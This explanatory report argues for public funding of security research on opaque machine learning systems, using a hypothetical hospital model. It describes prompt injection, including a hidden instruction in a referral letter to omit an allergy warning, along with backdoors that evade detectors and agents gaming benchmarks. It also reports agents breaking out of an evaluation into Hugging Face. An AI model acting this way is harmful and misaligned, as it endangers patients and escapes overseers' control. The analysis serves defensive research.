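# Research investment in the security of opaque machine learning systems used in sensitive applications

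## What opaque machine learning systems are and what it means for them to be secure

Machine learning is a way of making software by fitting it to examples. To make a program that spots tumours on scans, a developer collects scans that doctors have labelled, rather than writing down what a tumour looks like. The developer then runs a training algorithm, which adjusts the numbers inside a large mathematical function until the function's outputs match the labels closely enough. Engineers call those numbers parameters, or weights, and the function with its final weights is the model. Predictive models sort or score their inputs. Generative models, which include the large language models behind chatbots, produce text or images.

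A machine learning system is opaque if nobody can predict or explain its behaviour by reading its code or parameters, or if its owner withholds them. A sensitive application is one in which failure can kill people, deprive them of liberty, lose large sums of money or harm national security.

A hypothetical hospital buys access to a vendor's model that reads scans and patient notes and drafts orders for drugs and further tests. A clinician approves each order. The hospital sends data to the vendor's servers and receives the drafts, but it never sees the model's weights. The elements of this example are ordinary. *Cyber Hard Problems* (2025), a survey of unsolved security problems by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, lists medical image analysis among the existing safety-critical uses of AI and notes that such systems generally advise a person who remains accountable.

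### How a trained model differs from written software

Programmers write each line of a conventional program for a purpose that a reviewer can check. A machine learning model instead gets its weights, which can number in the hundreds of billions, from training. Each weight's value depends on the whole run of training examples, so no single weight has a purpose that a reviewer could check. The National Academies conclude that even with full access to a neural network and its parameters, people cannot reliably predict what it will do and often cannot guarantee that it will never do a particular thing.

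Part of the difficulty is that there is usually no specification to check the model against, meaning an exact statement of what the system must and must not do. At a National Academies workshop, Anish Athalye of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology listed "What is the specification of a machine learning system?" among the questions whose answers would make these systems more secure. A full specification for the hospital's model would have to define a tumour in terms of pixels, and the developer used machine learning because nobody could write that definition. Partial specifications, such as "never draft a dose above this ceiling", are easier to write, and formal verification has to start from those. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification for every input in a stated set.

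Ordinary software is also hard to secure, because few practices reliably show that a program meets its security requirements, and the requirements themselves are hard to write. But developers can usually trace a flaw to a faulty line of code, change it and ship the fix. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) reports on a 2022 workshop at which security practitioners, lawyers and officials asked how far this routine carries over to AI. It works poorly there. Repairing a model may mean retraining it, which can be expensive and can make the model worse on ordinary inputs, and sometimes no repair is feasible. When companies continually retrain a model on new data, an attack or a defence that worked on one version may also fail on the next. Musser and colleagues expected that owners would more often leave systems with known weaknesses running and try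 to limit the damage.

They also found deep uncertainty about what counts as a weakness. For example, a person wearing sunglasses may defeat a facial recognition system, but without a specification to settle the question, it's hard to say whether that is an attack or ordinary behavior.

### Three sources of opacity

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine Thinks* (2016) gives three reasons why people cannot see how systems such as spam filters, fraud detectors and credit scores work. Companies and states keep them secret, most people lack the technical training to understand them, and machine learning algorithms at a useful scale are inherently opaque, even to experts.

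Research funding can help most with opacity that comes from scale, because nobody yet knows how to turn billions of weights into an account that a person can check. Lack of expertise can be addressed mainly through teaching and salaries. Secrecy is mostly for contracts, regulators and courts to address, though research can reduce the drawbacks of disclosure. The National Academies want outside reviewers to get "graduated degrees of transparency" focused on the attributes that matter for security, and researchers need to work out how a reviewer could reach a sound judgement from partial access.

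If the vendor published everything, the hospital could hire an expert, but the expert would find the weights about as hard to interpret as the vendor's own engineers do. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warn that organisations may be unable to audit a model's weights for vulnerabilities in the way they can often audit open-source code. Disclosure wouldn't make the model readable, but it would still be useful because it would reveal the training records and the vendor's own test results, and permit stronger tests.

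### Security, safety and reliability

Security means protecting a system's intended behaviour, data and availability from deliberate attack. Safety means keeping harm acceptably low, whether it results from an accident or an attack. Reliability means that the system does its job under ordinary conditions.

The hospital can suffer a failure of reliability, security or safety without the others. If it replaces a scanner and the model starts to miss fractures because the new images are slightly darker, the model has become unreliable, though no one intended it. If a patient who is suing over an accident alters a scan file so that the model reports a fracture that isn't there, that is a breach of security. A safety failure occurs if the model drafts a standard dose without the record of a patient's kidney disease, which nobody sent, and a tired clinician signs the order and the patient is harmed.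 The dose was correct for the notes the model received, the model worked as its developers intended, and nobody attacked it. A clinician could plausibly approve such an order, because people tend to favor a machine's decision. The National Academies say this tendency, called automation bias, makes the weaknesses of AI systems worse.

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues draws the same boundary between security and reliability. It leaves out failures, such as inaccuracy, that arise from design flaws with no adversary present.

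Evidence that a system is reliable also provides very little evidence that it is secure. A vendor can measure accuracy on ten thousand ordinary scans and report an average, but an adversary looks for the scan on which the model fails. A model that errs on one scan in a million is extremely reliable, yet it offers no protection against someone who can produce that scan at will. Reliability and security can even conflict. According to Vassilev and colleagues, models optimised for accuracy alone tend to do worse under attack, and models hardened against attack may lose accuracy.

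### The main classes of attack

Any claim about security needs a threat model, which states what the adversary wants, knows and can do. NIST classifies attacks along these lines. The adversary may want to make the system unavailable, make it misbehave, extract private information or, with generative models, get around the owner's restrictions on use. The adversary may have full knowledge of the model (a white-box attack), only the ability to send inputs and see the outputs (a black-box attack), or something in between. The current edition of NIST's taxonomy, from March 2025, describes four broad classes of attack that matter for the hospital.

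In an evasion attack, the adversary changes the model's input, not the model itself, to cause an error. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and the changes are often too slight for a person to notice. Images suit this well because pixel values can be adjusted by small amounts. An attacker with white-box access can compute how changing each pixel would affect the model's output, then adjust all the pixels to increase the model's error, whereas training uses the same kind of computation to reduce it. Researchers have used altered images to make models mistake stop signs for speed limit signs and to make autonomous vehicles swerve into lanes of oncoming traffic.

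In data poisoning, an adversary tampers with training data to make the model less accurate overall or to make it fail on a few chosen cases. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, an attacker could add a small mark to the corner of some training scans and label those scans with the wrong answer. The model then performs normally on clean scans but gives the attacker's answer whenever the mark appears. A supplier with access to the model's weights can also insert a backdoor directly.

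An attacker could plausibly tamper with training data. Large datasets are often lists of links to files on other people's servers, so in most cases no single party controls everything that went into a large general-purpose model. Later training does not reliably remove the effects of poisoned data. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which poisoned behaviour persisted through safety training. They also cite a theoretical construction of backdoors that no test could detect, though it is not yet known whether anyone can make it practical.

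In an extraction attack, an adversary queries a model to get information out of it. The adversary may be able to tell whether a given person's record was in the training data, or reconstruct parts of that data. If the vendor trained on records from a cancer clinic, learning that a hospital patient's record was included could suggest that the patient had cancer. An adversary can also try to copy the model itself. An exact copy is not feasible, but a different model that performs about as well may be enough, and the adversary can use it to prepare white-box attacks on the original.

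Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee of privacy for training data, and such guarantees are rare in this field. It is a family of techniques, mostly based on adding random noise, that limits what anyone can learn about a single record from an output. The limit depends on a number, ε. In the pure form of the definition, adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε gives stronger protection but reduces accuracy, so practitioners often settle for large values. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of the 2020 US census release, with ε = 19.61. Since e^19.61 is roughly 330 million, the formal guarantee is very loose. The real protection may be much better, because the analysis assumes the worst case, but it is difficult to estimate. The guarantee also covers only the data and does not prevent someone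 from copying the model.

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material a language model reads, which the model then follows. Developers' instructions and outsiders' text reach the model through the same channel, so it cannot reliably tell a command from a document that contains one. Attackers have exploited the same weakness in databases for decades by typing commands into web forms. NIST separates direct attacks, in which the user types the hostile text, from indirect prompt injection, in which a third party plants it in something the model will later read. The familiar direct attack is the jailbreak, which gets a chatbot to break its owner's rules. The hospital faces the indirect kind. A referral letter could carry a line in white type that tells the model to leave out an allergy warning, and neither the doctor who uploads the letter nor the patient would know. If the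 model can also operate other software, the same trick could make it send records elsewhere. Vassilev and colleagues say that current defences do not give full protection, and suggest that designers assume such attacks are possible wherever a model reads untrusted text.

Musser and colleagues wrote in 2023 that most attacks on machine learning systems had occurred in research settings, with some evidence of attacks by real hackers. By 2025, the NIST taxonomy described attacks demonstrated under real-world conditions, with steadily growing sophistication and impact. The machine learning algorithms in wide use have no security proofs comparable to those in cryptography, where designers can often prove a scheme secure under stated conditions. Engineers therefore mostly adopt defences because they seem to work, and rely on them until someone finds an attack that defeats them.

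### Two senses of "AI security"

Everything so far concerns attacks on models, which is the narrow sense of "AI security". Many people use the term more broadly. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda from the research institute RAND, the security company Irregular and others, also covers the theft of model weights, the protection of the computers that hold them, and cyberattacks that AI systems assist or carry out themselves. Whether stealing a model counts as an attack in the narrow sense depends on the method. Copying a model by sending it thousands of queries counts, but breaking into the vendor's data centre and downloading the weights does not, and NIST leaves that to conventional cybersecurity. From here on, "AI security" has the narrow sense except where an agenda is identified as using the broad one.

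The difference matters for funding because a budget for AI security in the broad sense could go entirely to guarding data centres and make the hospital no more secure.

### What the hospital cannot find out

Before it lets the model near patients, the hospital would want to know at least the following:

- Who could have tampered with the training data. Few developers of large general-purpose models publish key details of their sources.
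- Whether the model contains a backdoor. The hospital can try as many inputs as it likes, but it doesn't know what the trigger would look like.
- How small a change to a scan is enough to reverse a finding, and how much skill it would take to find that change. Published results on defences are routinely impossible to compare, because researchers use different assumptions and methods.
- Whether text in a letter or a note can alter an order.
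- What an outsider with an account at the same vendor could learn about the hospital's patients, if the vendor trains on their records.
- Whether any of the answers will survive the vendor's next update.

In practice, the buyer will have to rely on the vendor's word. The National Academies describe this as normal for software buyers. They say that vendors resist opening their products to evaluators, and buyers rely on the vendor's own statement or a third party's judgement. The licence typically disclaims liability and may even forbid buyers to assess the product themselves. Some buyers also use red-teaming, in which people or programs try to break the system as an adversary would, but it is expensive, needs expertise and covers only a small part of what could go wrong.

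A stricter contract could help with some of this by requiring the vendor to list its data sources, share its test reports, permit independent tests and announce updates in advance. The hospital could then begin to build an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe or secure for this particular use. But no contract can get the hospital proof that the model has no backdoor, or a reliable measure of how hard the model is to fool, because the vendor doesn't have these either.

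## The argument for funding this research, and what earlier programmes produced

No vendor will be able to answer all of the hospital's questions until somebody pays for the research. The argument that governments and charities should do so has five premises:

- Organisations are putting opaque models into sensitive uses.
- Nobody can now establish that those models are secure.
- Research could change that.
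- Private developers will not pay for enough of it.
- Lack of money is among the things that hold the research back.

The conclusion depends on all of these claims. If the research were hopeless, for instance, or if companies were about to do it anyway, the money would do more good elsewhere. The claim about research is the easiest to check, because US agencies have paid for this kind of work since 2017 and many of the results are available.

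### Opaque models in sensitive uses

Evidence that companies are adopting AI is easier to find than evidence of how much they use it in sensitive applications. The consultancy McKinsey, in *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software), up from 27% a year earlier. This is weak evidence about hospitals or power grids, because using an agent to file expense claims is very different from using one to draft drug orders.

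Better evidence comes from institutions close to sensitive operations. *AI Forge* (2026) is a research plan from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage research for the US military. It starts from the premise that AI is entering warfighting, where systems must act faster than people have traditionally been able to supervise. DARPA has an interest in promoting its own programme. The National Academies have less of a stake, and they count medical image analysis among the existing safety-critical uses of AI.

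This research is needed even though a person still makes the decision in most of these uses. If a clinician approves every order, an attacker who manipulates the model's output still has to get past the clinician, but automation bias means clinicians will miss some errors. Human review is also no help where the system has to act before anyone can check it.

Even an organisation that supervises its own systems carefully is not protected from other people's. In June 2026, AI agents reached the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without authorisation. In July, agents OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for much of the field. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

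### Whether anyone can establish that they are secure

The hospital's list of unanswered questions is most of the evidence for this premise. DARPA adds that today's benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, do not credibly predict an agent's real-world performance. They leave out much of the complexity of real operations, and a capable agent can learn to recognise a test and game it.

The break-in at Hugging Face is limited evidence for this. No adversary had fooled the agents or tampered with them, so in the narrow sense of AI security it was a failure of containment, not an attack on a model. But it does show that a leading developer failed to keep its own models inside a test even with full access to them, which the hospital does not have.

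The hospital needs to know roughly how much it would cost an attacker to fool its model, more than it needs proof that the model is secure. Nobody can establish that its ordinary software is secure either, and hospitals get by with backups, insurance and tight limits on what each program may do. A sceptic could therefore say, with some justification, that the premise sets an absurd standard. The hospital could reasonably accept a model that would cost a million dollars to fool, but at present nobody can tell it whether the figure is a million dollars or fifty dollars.

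### Explainable AI

DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) programme is the oldest of the relevant programmes. DARPA formulated it in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), a retrospective co-written by its managers. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists $17.4 million for it in fiscal 2018, $18.8 million in 2019 and a request for $26.1 million in 2020. If Congress granted the request, those three years cost about $62 million.

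DARPA's explainable AI programme aimed to help the people who use a model, such as intelligence analysts or operators of autonomous vehicles, understand when to rely on it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes two kinds of test problem, which were picking out events of interest in a mixture of media and making decisions for an autonomous system on simulated missions. Research teams built models that could explain their outputs and interfaces to present the explanations, while others studied the psychology of explanation. The teams showed their first working systems in May 2018. The programme assumed a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, because the most accurate methods of the day, such as deep neural networks, were often the hardest to explain.

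XAI produced a public software toolkit and a set of user studies. People generally preferred systems that gave explanations, but the explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of reading them could interfere with the task. These findings are useful, but they don't settle whether an explanation accurately reflects what the model computed. Five years after XAI ended, DARPA wrote that many interpretability methods still offer only correlations, such as "this feature mattered", and cannot identify which internal mechanism caused a decision. It also warned that systems that generate explanations automatically may produce fluent accounts that are unfaithful to the model, leading people to trust it too much.

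The programme was always only indirectly relevant to security. A radiologist can learn something about a scan from an explanation of why the hospital's model flagged it, but can't learn from that explanation how the model would respond to a trigger that nobody has tested.

### GARD

DARPA's next programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), focused on adversaries. In its initial description, quoted in Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019), DARPA called the field "increasingly pessimistic" because defences might prove much harder to design than attacks. Existing defences worked only against the attacks their designers had in mind.

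DARPA's *GARD* sets out three goals: a theory of why machine learning systems are vulnerable, defences that work against broad categories of attack, and a testbed that evaluates defences in realistic scenarios. Companies and universities did the work. Intel led one team with the Georgia Institute of Technology and described its part as a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports a request for $10 million in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the programme was closing. It gives no other annual figures.

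The testbed, Armory, is the clearest success. Researchers can use it to run a defence against known attacks, change the scenario and repeat the test. GARD also paid to extend the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks and defences that, according to DARPA (2021), began outside the programme. Both are public, as are GARD's dataset of physical adversarial patches (printed patterns that make a model miss or misidentify an object) and a set of sample defences from Google on which researchers can practise.

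Whether GARD achieved the other two goals is much more doubtful. Matt Turek, a deputy director of the DARPA office that ran the programme, said in 2024 that it had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both noise patterns and physical tricks, such as a sticker that makes a model mistake a tank for a school bus. DARPA passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, DefenseScoop reported. Turek may well be right, but the best available defences can still be poor. A year later, NIST's taxonomy still reported no security proofs for the algorithms in wide use. In 2026 DARPA was again asking researchers for uniform measures of performance under attack, and for benchmarks credible enough to support deployment decisions. GARD gave researchers a common place to test defences, but DARPA doesn't treat the measurement problem as solved.

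### TrojAI

The programme closest to the hospital's needs was TrojAI, run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019 and began work in 2020. The aim was to determine whether a finished model from an outside supplier contained a backdoor, with little or no knowledge of how the supplier had trained it. In 2022 IARPA added a second phase to cover more kinds of model and to find ways to remove backdoors.

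*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes an unusually careful test. Evaluators trained collections of models, planted backdoors in some of them and kept part of each collection secret. Competing teams submitted detection programs, which the evaluators ran on the secret models. Later rounds introduced new kinds of model and trigger. The models included image classifiers, language models, game-playing and control systems, and models for cybersecurity.

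The teams converged on two methods. In weight analysis, a program looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights, usually after comparing many clean models with many backdoored ones. This is fast and needs no inputs, but it works less well as models grow. In trigger inversion, a program works backwards from the model's behaviour to search for an input pattern that would set off a backdoor. This takes far more computing power, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially on the larger models of the later rounds.

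Some detectors were extremely good. In a 2024 round on large language models, four teams reached a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0. ROC-AUC, the usual measure, is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gets 0.5.

But every backdoor in that round worked more than 95% of the time when its trigger appeared. The evaluators later ran the four teams' best detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. The scores varied widely, and the worst fell to roughly the level of guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and a similar experiment on question-answering models had lowered detectors' scores only slightly, by a median of less than 0.05. Still, the result suggests that an attacker could escape detection simply by making a backdoor less reliable. A weak backdoor needs fewer poisoned training examples,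 and an attacker who can present the trigger many times doesn't need it to work every time.

A detector that did well on one kind of model also rarely worked well on another. Teams had to do substantial new work to move from images to language, and detectors often overfitted, learning the peculiarities of one round's models and doing worse on others. Many were sensitive to details such as how fast and how long the developer had trained the model. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining detectors from a single team, which is some argument for funding several groups at once.

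Researchers also found that clean models can behave as if they had backdoors. A model may learn to associate cows with grass because its training pictures show them together, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural trojans", and they kept causing false alarms. The hospital would presumably want to know about such a flaw even if nobody planted it, but it would be wrong to accuse the vendor of sabotage.

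A person may not be able to recognise a trigger even after a detector has recovered it. In a 2024 competition, entrants tried to reconstruct triggers from an image model with 16 backdoors. The organisers disclosed 12 of the backdoors and kept the other four secret. They then showed the reconstructions to 100 people, who tried to pick each trigger from a list of eight options. The entry from TrojAI's evaluators had the second-highest average recognition rate. For that entry, 92% of people recognised a clownfish, but only 5% recognised wood grain, which is worse than chance.

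Removing backdoors remains an unsolved problem. Retraining and other repairs made them less effective while preserving much of the model's ordinary accuracy, but Reese and colleagues say that defenders cannot be certain a repaired model is free of them. They describe large language models as a security crisis because the range of possible text triggers is too vast for traditional detection. TrojAI did little work on models above seven billion parameters, and a vendor's model might be many times larger than any it tested. The programme also did not evaluate agents or advanced reasoning models.

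### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

In 2023, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures opened a $20 million programme of university grants for safety research, called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. NSF announced the first $10.9 million of awards that autumn. Applicants had to explain how they would show, by mathematical proof or experiment, that a whole system was safe, including in conditions its designers had not expected. NSF excluded projects that would improve safety only as a by-product of better accuracy.

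That exclusion was sensible because average accuracy reveals little about rare failures. But the grants went to separate projects with separate aims, and they have no shared set of tests like TrojAI's for judging what the funding achieved. So far the programme provides weak evidence either way about whether research can make these systems secure.

### What the record implies for new research

The programmes' managers have tended to describe them as successes. AFCEA's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'* reports that TrojAI's manager claimed an influence on the wider science before the programme had finished. A harsher reading is that DARPA and IARPA spent most of a decade on explanation, robustness and backdoors, that all three are still on DARPA's list of problems in 2026, and that more money would produce similar results. Theoretical work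 on undetectable backdoors suggests that some of the problems may not have solutions at all.

Research programmes can be useful without producing complete solutions. Before the TrojAI programme, a hospital checking a model for backdoors would have had no good basis for choosing a detection method or knowing which kinds of model defeat it. Negative results can also redirect effort. DARPA now considers it probably intractable to guarantee the integrity of training data gathered from the whole internet, and wants researchers to limit the damage from bad data instead. If a hospital knew that no scan of a finished model could rule out a backdoor, it could focus on checking suppliers and restricting what the model may do.

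Timing is a harder problem. IARPA announced TrojAI in the same month that OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. By the time the programme ended, models had grown to hundreds of billions of parameters and companies were using them to run agents. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that this growth is outpacing the defences. DARPA plans to revise its new list of problems every six months, which may help, but it won't make each problem quicker to solve.

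The evidence therefore supports a weaker premise than the argument relies on. Research has produced shared tests, partial defences and a much better understanding of what fails, but not yet a way for a buyer to establish that a large opaque model is secure. There is no strong reason to expect the next programme of the same size to produce one.

### Whether private developers will pay

DARPA claims that the security problems it lists are "underfunded and under-explored" because they offer no immediate commercial payoff. NSF, a partner in the programme, makes the same claim in nearly the same words. Neither puts a figure on the shortfall. Both agencies need the claim to justify spending public money. The AI companies that helped DARPA agree on its list at a workshop in January 2026 also stand to benefit from research that others pay for.

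There are good economic reasons to believe that vendors will underinvest in security. When a hospital's model harms a patient, much of the cost falls on the patient and the hospital, because the vendor's licence typically disclaims liability. The hospital can't tell a secure model from an insecure one, so it has little reason to pay extra for the secure one. A vendor also has little reason to develop a trustworthy public test of security, since it would be paying for something its competitors could use for free.

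However, the leading developers do not seem indifferent to security. They have much to lose from a scandal, and they spend heavily on employing their own specialists and hiring outsiders to attack their models before release. Some also accept delays. Axios reported in August 2026 that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had put a two-week pause on the training it does to prepare its latest models for deployment. The pause must have been expensive.

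Part of this spending goes on AI security in the broad sense, such as protecting weights from theft and keeping agents contained. The rest mostly protects the developer's own products, and a company can keep what it learns to itself. None of it necessarily helps a hospital that wants to compare two vendors, or one whose vendor is a small firm that adapted someone else's model. Intel and Google both worked on GARD's problems and released their results publicly, but they did so in a programme DARPA paid for. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a partial counterexample, because its developers started it without GARD funding.

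The premise that companies will not fund this research probably holds for only some problems. Developers that sell agents have a strong commercial interest in stopping prompt injection, because customers will not let an agent read their email if any stranger can take over the agent. They have much less interest in a method that lets outsiders search a finished model for backdoors, or in keeping a battlefield system secure while it learns from data that an enemy can manipulate. DARPA's position is also milder than its slogan. It hopes to reduce the risk of early research until companies find it worth investing in, which implies that they would eventually pay.

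A government could also address the market failure by making vendors liable for the harm that insecure models cause, though this seems more likely to complement public research than to replace it. Vendors could then fund whatever research would reduce their bills, which might work better than grants where harm is easy to trace. But without a credible way to measure security, courts would have to guess how secure a model could reasonably have been, and insurers would have to guess at the risk they were pricing.

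### Whether money is the constraint

TrojAI provides the most concrete evidence that a shortage of money limits this work. Evaluators trained 209 language models for one round of the competition, but lacked the time and resources to examine more than 40 of them when they studied how backdoors show up inside the models. In the experiment with weak backdoors, they ran only each team's best detector because the detectors took so long to run. Training good sets of clean and backdoored models also became harder as models grew. More computers would have eased all of these problems, and DARPA's new programme promises university teams access to computing power and models on the scale that leading companies use.

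Funding for these programmes has been small compared with DARPA's related spending. For fiscal 2020, DARPA requested $26.1 million for XAI and $258.9 million for its conventional cybersecurity project. DARPA told DefenseScoop that it had invested more than $2 billion through one of its AI campaigns since 2018, compared with $10 million for GARD in 2024. These differences don't prove that a larger share would achieve more.

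The best objection to more funding is that money can't buy what the research most needs. TrojAI could begin work on large language models only after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers in February 2023, and a larger IARPA budget would not have forced another company to release its own. Nobody knows how to remove a backdoor completely, and a larger grant doesn't guarantee that someone will find a way. IARPA also published its datasets and ran a public leaderboard, but Reese and colleagues admit that outside researchers were less involved than they had hoped.

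These points show that money isn't sufficient, but the premise is only that money is one of the bottlenecks. Funding would help most with work that is mostly running many experiments on many models, and least where a company controls access to the models or the field lacks a workable idea. A funder would get more for its money if it could negotiate access to models as well as pay for computers.

### Keeping opaque models out instead

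Some people would reject the argument for funding this research because they see a cheaper remedy. They would say that if nobody can show that opaque models are secure, organisations should stop using them where failure is serious. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for a similar position in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She was more concerned with accountability than with attacks, but the remedy would apply to both.

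Rudin argued that an explanation of an opaque model is a second, simpler model that imitates the first, and that it must sometimes be wrong about the first or it could replace it. She also disputed the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability assumed in XAI. On data with meaningful categories, such as criminal or credit records, simple models often do about as well as opaque ones. She cited a few rules based on age, sex and past offences that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in US courts. She proposed that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision when an interpretable one performs equally well.

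Where that condition holds, an opaque model seems to offer little in return for its risks, and a funder should prefer the simple model to ten years of research on securing the opaque one. A readable model isn't necessarily secure, because an applicant who can read a lender's rules knows exactly which entry to falsify. But the lender can read them too, so it knows which entries to verify and can confirm that no hidden rule exists.

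The condition is much less likely to hold for the hospital. Rudin and other researchers have built more interpretable image classifiers, but a system that reads scans and free-text notes and drafts orders from both depends on abilities that, for now, only large opaque models have. Banning such a system would mean losing whatever good it does. Tumours that it would have caught might be missed, and nobody would know that the ban was the reason. An armed force that gave up such systems would also have to worry about an enemy that kept using them.

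A ban would not remove the need for research either. Regulators would have to decide which uses to cover and what evidence would justify an exception, which would require the same measurements of security that the hospital lacks. A ban would also do nothing about agents that arrive from outside, as they did at Medicare and Hugging Face. The proposal is strongest as a default under which operators use an interpretable model where one is good enough, and keep opaque models out of the most dangerous roles until vendors can produce evidence of their security. This default would weaken the case for public funding in one respect, because vendors who wanted to sell to hospitals would have a reason to pay for some of the research themselves.

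## Measuring security by testing

The obvious way for the hospital to check the vendor's model is to run it on past cases, ask clinicians to judge every draft order, and count the harmful ones. If they judge 3,000 orders and find none harmful, the true rate of harmful orders could still be above zero, but a short calculation gives an upper limit.

### What a run of clean results shows

If the model has probability p of drafting a harmful order in each case, and the cases are independent, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance is below 5% when p is above about 3/n. After n clean results, the hospital can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

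For the hospital, 3,000 clean results put the rate below about one in 1,000. If the model drafts 200 orders a day, that still allows for a harmful draft every five days. Stricter claims need many more trials:

| Claim: fewer than one harmful order in | Clean results needed | Time to collect them at 200 orders a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 15 days |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 5 months |
| 100,000 | 300,000 | 4 years |
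| 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 41 years |

Medical researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial suffers a suspected side effect, and drug regulators require it, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that reviewers should ask how thoroughly a trial looked for harm. The hospital should ask the same about its own test, because if its clinicians notice only half of the harmful orders, the limit doubles to 6/n.

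The test cases also have to resemble the hospital's real ones. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that the same software can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict the difference. A vendor's results from a children's hospital would therefore be weak evidence about a cancer ward. Strictly speaking, each update to the model also resets the count, because a repair can introduce a new fault, and another long run without failures seems to be the only way to gain confidence that it hasn't.

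### Failures too rare to test for

Some systems must fail so rarely that no test could be long enough to confirm it. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement for civil airliners of less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. This is reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met the requirement would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the target takes about three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years of testing a single copy.

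Two papers from 1993 reached the same conclusion by different calculations. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long a tester would expect to wait for the first failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The expected wait was over a million years with one copy running and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

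Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone with no prior opinion should believe after watching a system run for t₀ hours without failure. On their assumptions, the chance that it survives another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). The system therefore has an even chance of surviving for as long again as it has already run, so it would have to run for a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of surviving a billion more.

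Engineers have looked for ways around this. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement, but the remaining faults are those that rarely cause errors. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Another is to have separate teams build two versions and hope that they don't fail together. In experiments, this helped much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently, because some inputs are hard for every team. If two models each miss one tumour in 1,000, both will probably miss the same tumour far more often than once in a million, because faint tumours are hard for both to detect.

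Faster computers have helped more. When Littlewood and Strigini returned to the argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they accepted that faster simulation had made very long tests feasible. Such tests are still limited by how faithful the simulation is and whether the outputs are judged correctly. Judging the outputs is a serious problem for the hospital, because somebody would have to judge three million draft orders.

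People sometimes take this argument too far. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that they were being cited for a fixed limit on what testing can establish. They had set no such limit, because it depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford. Not every sensitive use needs to be as reliable as an airliner, either. A moderately reliable machine can reduce harm if it replaces error-prone human work, and clinicians sometimes order the wrong dose too. If the hospital would accept one harmful draft in 10,000, with a clinician checking each one, five months of trials could determine whether the model is reliable enough, but not whether it is secure.

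### Why the rule fails against an adversary

The rule of three applies when test cases come from the same source as the inputs the model will receive in use, but an adversary chooses the input. Suppose the vendor tries 300 referral letters with hidden instructions and none of them changes an order. By the rule, fewer than about 1% of letters from the same pool would work. An attacker has no reason to draw from that pool, and the test puts no limit on how often a letter unlike those 300 would work.

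The vendor has measured the success rate of the attacks that somebody tried. Under the same threat model, a better attacker can do at least as well by using those attacks and looking for others, so the measured rate is a lower bound on what the best attacker would achieve. A single successful attack proves that the model is breakable. Further testing can raise the lower bound, but it never gives an upper bound, because a failed attack shows only that this attempt didn't work.

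The rule of three can also work in an attacker's favor. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A filter advertised as blocking 99% of attacks therefore offers little protection if attackers can easily make hundreds of attempts and nobody notices the failures.

Physical objects are easier to test than software. The National Academies give the example of a rope, whose strength an engineer can predict from a model and confirm by pulling on it. A rope that holds two tonnes will also hold one. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software usually has no such measure of stress, and fails on particular combinations of events that nobody thought to try. The National Academies add that security failures aren't random in the way an insurer's ordinary losses are. Such failures can also share hidden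 causes, so a flaw in one component affects every customer who depends on it.

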